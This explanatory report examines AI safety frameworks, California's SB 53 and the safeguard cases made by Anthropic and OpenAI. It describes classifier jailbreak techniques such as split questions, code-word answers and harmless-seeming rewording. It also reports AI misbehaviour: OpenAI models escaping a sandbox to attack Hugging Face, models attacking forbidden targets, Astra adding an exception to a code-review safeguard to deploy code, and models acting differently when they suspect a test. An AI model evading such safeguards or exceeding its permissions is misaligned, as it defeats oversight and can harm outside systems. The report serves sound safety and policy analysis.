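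Anthropic has also separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that Anthropic produced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the legal document is easy to satisfy. The article argues the case of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this issue, but the problem it describes is real, because a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

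### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, the Midas Project used public documents to accuse OpenAI of violating its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation depends on a few words in the framework, which the group treated as legally binding.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Its table of requirements for such models includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, meaning safeguards against harm that a model causes on its own initiative. OpenAI states this requirement without conditions, but in the next column it describes the risk behind the requirement as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

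In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI said it had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. In a note, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

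According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also said that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, because proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

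The framework's wording favors the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI included long-range autonomy as a condition in its description of the risk but not in the requirement. Another table in the framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the description explains what the safeguards are for.

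Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model was autonomous, and it admitted it had no robust test for autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, which the company took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy." But when Irregular, an outside security firm, ran a harder test of multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges.

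The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, pointed out that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, so by the same logic it should have assumed long-range autonomy too. This is the strongest argument against OpenAI because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the table.

No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

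Without inside access, outsiders could show that OpenAI had listed a requirement and that its monitoring fell short of what a report on internal deployment would need. But they couldn't tell whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy or how widely OpenAI's staff were using it. SB 53 does little to give outsiders this information, because developers send their assessments of the risk from internal use confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

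The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published a specific commitment and then disclosed what its monitoring could not do. As Mowshowitz observed, the law therefore punishes a company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. The disputed requirement does not appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now designates as its framework under SB 53, so a similar lapse today might violate the Preparedness Framework but not the law.

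### What the Hugging Face attack showed about incident reporting

The Midas Project repeated its charge in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean…*). The attack strengthened the case that OpenAI needed such safeguards by the summer, but it did not settle the February dispute because it involved newer models.

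OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, but California's law may not have required the company to report it to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the attack was not a critical safety incident because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

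The California Legislature did include one other kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception when the developer is running a test designed to bring out that behavior. KQED took the exception to cover OpenAI's test, but that is debatable because OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

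In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the law the year before, and quoted an executive at another AI company who said the new costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI may have wanted to improve safety, limit competition, or both, but the proposal would address a gap in the law either way.

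California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also used other powers to obtain information. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in November. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it. He also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). These claims are unproven, but the lawsuit could bring out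 internal evidence that SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish.

### The White House Accord

The US has no comparable federal law. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. On September 29, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* calls the voluntary accord a "self-regulatory safety framework."

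## What has Anthropic published about its safeguards?

Anthropic published two documents about its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a 25-page argument that the protections against misuse are good enough. It is a redacted version of an internal report that the company's policy required.

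Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, without having determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them. It had started preparing them after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell well short of the threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the protections running before they became mandatory, and expected to find faults in the first version. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of those tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic kept evaluating the model after release and said it might return to weaker protections if the results allowed.

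### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

Anthropic's policy required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In the deployment report, Anthropic wrote that it could not quantify this requirement because nobody has solid statistics on weapons attacks that use AI. Instead, it aimed to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block every route, however unlikely, or stop every attempt.

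Anthropic had a fair argument that its policy didn't require perfect safeguards, since the policy included rules for fixing jailbreaks and so must have allowed for some. But the policy also called for red-teaming to show that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help. A safeguard can be a significant obstacle and still leave a determined attacker with a reasonable chance of success, so it may not meet that standard. Anthropic explained how it read the policy, so outsiders can at least see that it chose a lenient reading.

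The attackers in Anthropic's threat model have a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. After consulting specialists, including some from Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, the company concluded that the most worrying projects take weeks or months and that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions. A useful jailbreak would therefore have to be universal and leave the answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and most of the report is about making such jailbreaks rare.

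Anthropic excluded from its main analysis threats in which a short exchange with the model would give an attacker enough help. It said it wasn't confident about this exclusion, since someone might get a good plan in an afternoon and spend months carrying it out alone. It also claimed less protection against weapons approaches it hadn't studied. Outsiders can't judge how much danger these exclusions leave, because Anthropic didn't publish the details of its threat models, to avoid giving attackers ideas.

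### The layers of defense

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added real-time classifiers to the trained refusals used in earlier models. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 standard also concerns chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. More powerful classifiers examined conversations afterward. They can reveal a jailbreak in use and help Anthropic estimate how often the real-time classifiers fail, but they run too late to stop an answer.

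Anthropic also relied on outsiders to find jailbreaks. It offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and calculated that the top prize would pay a skilled attacker $520 an hour if the work took 50 hours. It hired threat intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for access keys stolen from customers it had exempted from the classifiers. In many cases, it expected to adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of learning of a jailbreak, but a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

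### The evidence behind the classifiers

The main research behind this system is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Three of its results are well known but do not all describe the same system. They are more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, a rise of only 0.38 percentage points in refusals, and a 23.7% increase in computation.

The red-teaming tested a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively participated. Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. A language model compared each answer with answers from a model that had no safeguards, and counted it as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail. None of the 113 reports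 submitted succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at about 4,700 hours, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, and warned that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports. A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it as a product.

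The figures for refusals and extra compute come from a later system, which used smaller classifiers and a new set of rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. But no human red team attacked it for the paper, so the paper shows only that the earlier system was very hard to break and that the later one was practical to run.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a version of the system that covered chemical weapons. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results. Participants had seven days to get the system to give detailed answers to eight questions. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants then did, and 339 people got past the first question. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come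 close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. In the deployment report, Anthropic estimated that the successful participants had each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same weakness. But a real attacker might have much longer than a week, and the challenge ended just as people were beginning to succeed.

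### How well the evidence fits Claude Opus 4

The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 differed from those in the earlier tests. Anthropic acknowledged that they were smaller and that it had aimed for fewer false alarms, either of which could make them easier to get past. They also dealt with biology rather than chemistry, the subject of the public challenge.

Anthropic tested its new classifiers by replaying attacks that had worked in its earlier bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. They also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. These are good results against known attacks, but people trying to get past the new classifiers would look for new ones.

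Anthropic let people attack the new classifiers before release, and they found "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. Although this was the most relevant test in the report, Anthropic described it in the least detail. It didn't report how many people took part, how long they worked or exactly how many jailbreaks they found.

Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help much. It asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus, and split them into three groups of eight. The first group could use only the internet, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better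 than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day after technical problems.

This suggests that getting past a classifier can leave an attacker with a much less capable model. But with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would degrade the model's answers as much.

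To support its claim that it could fix jailbreaks quickly, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into earlier and later halves. It had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%.

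### One day in every five to ten

The report ends by listing seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. Anthropic considered the most important to be the use of a publicly known universal jailbreak. It expected a highly effective one to be available on at most 10–20% of days.

This estimate is unusually concrete, but it allows for a working jailbreak to be public on as many as 36 to 73 days a year. If Anthropic took five days to fix each one, there could be roughly 7 to 15 public jailbreaks a year. Anthropic gave reasons for expecting public jailbreaks to be rare, including the difficulty of finding them and the small number of legitimate users with a motive to look, but it didn't show how it arrived at the estimate.

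The case for tolerating such gaps assumes that attackers need help for weeks. An attacker who had to return to the model after each failed experiment would often find the jailbreak closed, but one who could ask every question in a single day would only need to wait for one gap. Anthropic acknowledged this uncertainty and said that even if a day were enough, its classifiers and the poor quality of most jailbroken answers would still reduce the risk, though with less assurance.

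Anthropic called the other six routes unlikely without estimating how often they might succeed. An attacker could find a private jailbreak, buy one, exploit a trusted customer's access, steal the model, use a stolen copy that someone else had shared, or learn enough from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic said it had designed the classifiers to block the last of these. Yet Sharma and colleagues had found that rewording harmful questions as harmless ones was among the most successful strategies against their prototype. They believed that many of the answers obtained this way were less useful than their scores suggested, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not measure this.

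Anthropic promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year, and to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of learning about any change that seriously weakened it. Anthropic replaced the policy behind this promise nine months later.

### What later classifiers achieved

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported new weaknesses in Anthropic's older classifiers. Some attackers hid a harmful question in pieces, for instance across a computer program, and told the model to put them together. Others had the model answer in code words, so a classifier that read only the answer did not flag it. Disguising answers like this can make the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

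The researchers then built three new versions. In the first, a single classifier read each answer together with the question. In the second, a classifier that needed little compute checked every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a better classifier. The third replaced the initial classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no compute. The table shows how the three versions performed in the bounty tests. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

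| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Classifier cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The results for the older system are relevant to the May 2025 report. That system checked questions and answers separately and protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic had used to test its ASL-3 classifiers before launch, so it was probably similar to what Claude Opus 4 had at release. The people who found its four universal jailbreaks reported needing an average of 27 hours, while the successful participants in the public challenge had needed about 50. The two tests used different questions and measured time differently, but breaking the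 classifiers may have taken much less effort than the 50-hour figure suggested.

The final version clearly takes less compute to run. The evidence that it is also more secure is weaker, despite 1,736 hours of red-teaming. At the older system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would have been about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also noted that expert attackers outside the bounty, using automated tools and substantial effort, had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although nobody in the bounty had. Even if nobody in a bounty finds a universal jailbreak, the most capable attackers may still succeed.

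The final version flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the 0.38% in the original paper, but most of that improvement had come earlier, with their older system, which refused 0.073%.

This paper explains how classifiers work and how they fail in more detail than the 2025 report does. It covers only one layer of defense and doesn't argue that the layers together are enough for a particular release, so it doesn't replace the rest of the report.

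### From Fable 5 to the risk reports

Anthropic widened its protections as its models improved. Claude Fable 5's guardrails covered chemistry as well as biology and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web. In a post about the biology safeguards, Anthropic said that when a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answers instead. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive for the user than a refusal would be. But Anthropic also has to show that Opus 5 can't give an attacker dangerous help, or that Opus 5's own safeguards would prevent it.

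Fortune (2026) reported two days after the launch that Anthropic was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests to Fable 5. Such secrecy makes a safeguard harder to check, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a classifier intervened. If the company tells users whenever a classifier intervenes, outsiders can at least measure how often legitimate questions trigger it.

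Anthropic has since moved to company-wide risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the August 2026 edition considers both the total risk and the risk Anthropic adds given that other companies' models exist. It also assesses dangers that the 2025 report did not address, such as models automating AI research. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a stronger internal model that it didn't plan to release.

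The August report also revealed a serious gap in the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap began the month Anthropic published its original argument.

In that argument, Anthropic had promised to keep testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. It had also written that a period in which the classifiers failed and the model answered harmful questions would be worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available, but that it expected such failures to be rare. The contractor chats don't show that anyone got help with a weapon, and contractors are probably easier to trace than anonymous customers. But red-teaming a classifier can't reveal that it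 is switched off somewhere else. Sharma and colleagues had encountered a smaller problem of this kind when a software error let the model keep writing briefly after a classifier had flagged its answer.

Outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it, and such disclosures are the main thing the risk reports have added. Anthropic also now publishes evidence from real use, whereas in 2025 it relied mostly on tests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biological misuse. The cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses.

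The wider scope makes the reasoning about any one release harder to follow. In the 2025 report, a reader could follow a novice trying to make a biological weapon through each layer of defense, ending with an estimate of how often the defenses would be open. A company-wide report has to cover many models and several kinds of harm. One of Anthropic's 2026 reports runs to more than 100 pages and includes an appendix of about a page on the company's ASL-2 and ASL-3 protections, followed by a fully redacted appendix. In the 2025 report, Anthropic gave a general notice of redaction and identified its detailed threat models and its arrangements for partners' systems as subjects it had kept internal.

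Longer documents are not necessarily more complete. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the company's model cards and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) highlights this concession in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

### The November 2026 release pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

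The release pause, which depends on better classifiers rather than a date, is separate from the six-week training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. The training delay was mainly meant to give the company time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic did not say its earlier findings were wrong, and the pause doesn't prove they were, because a classifier that is good enough for one model can be too weak for the next. In 2025, Anthropic was willing to accept a public jailbreak on one day in ten for a model that might not have been able to help a novice much. Accepting the same level of exposure would be far more dangerous with a model that certainly could.

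What the pause means for models already on sale is less clear. If Anthropic raised its standard only because the new models are more capable, its earlier findings could still hold. If it also discovered that attackers were getting past the classifiers more easily than it had thought, it would need to re-examine its findings for existing models. Amodei's statement doesn't settle this, since he did not specify which classifiers fell short, by how much, or how Anthropic had found out.

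The decision shows that Anthropic's reviews can end in a refusal to release, as they did with Mythos Preview in April. Outsiders will be able to see when general releases resume, but they would need the standard and the test results to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough.

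## How has OpenAI justified its findings that safeguards are sufficient?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. By September 2026, it was arguing that safeguards could contain Astra, a model it believed could break into well-defended systems without human help. In late September 2026, OpenAI was still publishing only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, in the system card.

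### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.6

In the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI said it was applying "safeguards consistent with High capability models" as a precaution, although no single test result put the model over the High threshold in biology. It explained that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could push a model over it. OpenAI's launch statement, quoted in the commentary *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, listed the safeguards as training to refuse dual-use requests (those that could serve either research or a weapon), classifiers and reasoning monitors that were always on, and enforcement against users who broke the rules.

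Much of the evidence in the card concerned the model's abilities rather than its safeguards. For example, seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could also set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI also left parts of its case unstated. The outside critique *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that the company had not said whether its protections against model theft met the High standard, and had said nothing about the risk from a misaligned model.

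When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it again treated the model as High in biology and relied on safeguards there. In cybersecurity, it still argued that the model was not capable enough to need the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that the security firm Pattern Labs tested the model on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, eight of the 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

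METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also tested GPT-5 and thought it unlikely that the model could sabotage AI development or copy itself and operate outside human control. But METR noted that if it had found significant risks, the best time to introduce mitigations would already have passed. A check shortly before release cannot prevent harm during development, which became a central issue with Astra.

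Until February 2026, OpenAI argued that its models were not capable enough in cybersecurity to need the safeguards its framework requires at the High capability level. That month, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so the framework required protection against theft and safeguards against misuse before an outside release. It also required the misalignment safeguards at the center of the Midas Project's complaint.

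OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after that. In GPT-5.5 and earlier models, a fast classifier flagged conversations about sensitive topics for closer checking. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the model's internal activity that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. It also improved the system's coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High in cybersecurity rather than Critical.

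The models' own refusals did not improve as steadily. On severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety in OpenAI's tests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.958. It scored higher on answering harmless questions, at 0.989 compared with 0.917. These scores cover only the model, so the overall system could still have become safer if the classifiers improved by more than the refusals declined.

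### The finding on Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. On September 1, it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later.

In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. According to the system card from the same month, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards "sufficient for Astra's public launch." OpenAI did not publish the recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the group attached conditions or whether any members disagreed.

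The public summary of the Astra report describes the routes to severe harm and many of the safeguards in detail, and it acknowledges several limitations. But it gives no overall assessment of the residual risk, which the framework calls for in the full report, and doesn't state how well each safeguard had to perform. OpenAI says it left out details unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a classifier's rules, but a weaker one for withholding a general statement of how much risk the company accepted.

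OpenAI said it had to address two pathways to severe cyber harm, misuse and unauthorized action by the model, both during development and before release. In biology, the model passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI still treated it as High only as a precaution.

### The case against misuse

OpenAI focused its cyber analysis on three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needed. It considered both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, a broader range than in the many arguments about biological weapons that focus on a lone novice.

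The main safeguards against misuse work in sequence:

| Safeguard | What it does | Evidence in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Astra declines prohibited requests, and declines a wider range from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Safety scores and jailbreak tests, largely compared with earlier models |
| Activation classifiers | They pause an answer when the model's internal activity looks suspicious, while a separate check decides whether to block it | Red-teaming of the model together with its safeguards |
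| Two-stage monitor | A fast classifier finds conversations about biology or hacking, and a second model judges the content and can block it | Tests of the whole monitor on difficult examples |
| Account enforcement | OpenAI can investigate, restrict or ban users who show a pattern of risky behavior | A description of the process, without detection rates or response times |

OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive cyber abilities for vetted users through a program called Daybreak.

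A biological weapons project would probably need repeated help, so OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create enough friction to stop it. This reasoning doesn't apply well to hacking, where one answer could be enough. OpenAI partly accounts for this by also tracking jailbreaks that work on only one task, if that task is an important step towards severe harm.

Hackers can also divide an attack into requests that look harmless on their own and spread them across conversations or accounts. OpenAI includes this in its threat model and says it has expanded what its monitors can see for users it considers high risk. An attacker who hasn't aroused suspicion might not receive that scrutiny. OpenAI does not report how often it catches these divided attacks.

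The strongest evidence that the safeguards prevent misuse comes from red-teaming the complete system. OpenAI replayed previously reported jailbreaks and tried systematic variations on known attacks. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Automated searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it responded with mitigations, which it continues to test. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

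One part of the automated testing used computing power equivalent to about 200,000 hours (almost 23 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI's internal testers could often see Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules, which gave them an advantage over ordinary attackers. OpenAI did not report how many new jailbreaks they found or how much work each one took. Finding very little after searching this hard under such favorable conditions would be strong evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

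OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort." Anthropic's 2025 report estimated how often a public jailbreak would be available, but OpenAI offers no similar estimate for Astra. OpenAI has a rapid-response team that works around the clock, but it does not say how quickly the team fixes a jailbreak, a measure its own framework suggests.

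Much of the remaining evidence compares Astra with its predecessors. For example, OpenAI found that the second stage of its misuse monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. Matching an earlier model's protection may not be enough when the new model can do far more damage. Astra's refusals improved considerably, which may compensate for the greater risk, but the comparison can't show whether the combined protection reached the level a Critical model needs.

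### The case against unauthorized actions

OpenAI relied mainly on alignment, meaning that Astra behaves as people intend, and used monitoring as a second layer of protection. A Critical cyber rating makes it hard to argue instead that Astra lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test based on the hacking exercise its models had been attempting at the time. It selected the hardest problems and, in the surrounding systems, planted a second, easier target that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked that target and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

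OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to see what Astra would do next. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra ran into a safeguard that prevented people from deploying unreviewed code, added an exception to it, and then tried to deploy the code. The monitor found no case in which Astra's behavior was part of a broader harmful plan.

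These results suggest that Astra stays within limits much more reliably than its predecessor did. Even so, at the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Most would probably fall far short of catastrophe, but rare failures matter more for a model with Astra's hacking skills, and 54,218 tasks are too few to rule out a catastrophic failure that occurs once in several million. OpenAI also warns that behavior on its staff's tasks does not directly measure what will happen outside the company.

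OpenAI acknowledges that the planted-target test covers only two services in an unusually difficult exercise, so a score of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. The model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In the replayed tasks, its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although the models may sometimes have recognized a test without expressing it. In simulations by the AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its task.

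The second layer of protection is a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions while it works, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. Because the monitor runs alongside Astra, harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI can't automatically pause some requests that developers send through its programming interface, because the monitor can't connect them into a continuous conversation. OpenAI also doesn't apply the monitor to an older interface in which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

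According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring of the model's reasoning was less reliable with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company decided to release Astra anyway because its tests showed that the model was more likely to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's case for release therefore depends more on the alignment results. The results from the replayed coding tasks also depend partly on monitoring, since OpenAI identified misbehavior by having an automated judge read the model's reasoning.

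The second pathway also applied inside OpenAI. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever an Astra model used tools, including in training. In August, OpenAI estimated that this kind of monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The expense suggests that the company took the risk seriously, but it gives little indication of how many dangerous actions the monitoring would catch.

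### Did OpenAI halt development as its framework requires?

OpenAI's framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. It also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, so the company had to write a Critical standard before work on Astra could continue.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before its finding of September 1. On August 7, it announced stricter security controls for Astra, including limits on its access to networks and tools. Eleven days later, OpenAI described some of these requirements in more detail. For example, it had designed its network controls so that breaking into one service would not by itself give an intruder access to the internet or other internal systems. OpenAI called these requirements its strictest level of security safeguards but did not present them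 as the Critical standard. They concerned research and training, and did not specify how well a released model had to resist misuse.

In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for Critical capabilities must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks. The safeguards must also rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model, and the model itself must meet a "very high standard" of alignment. OpenAI gave no numerical threshold for any of these requirements, and it published them at the same time as its finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

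OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but attributed that pause to the Hugging Face incident. It delayed larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer, and restarted one large run on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

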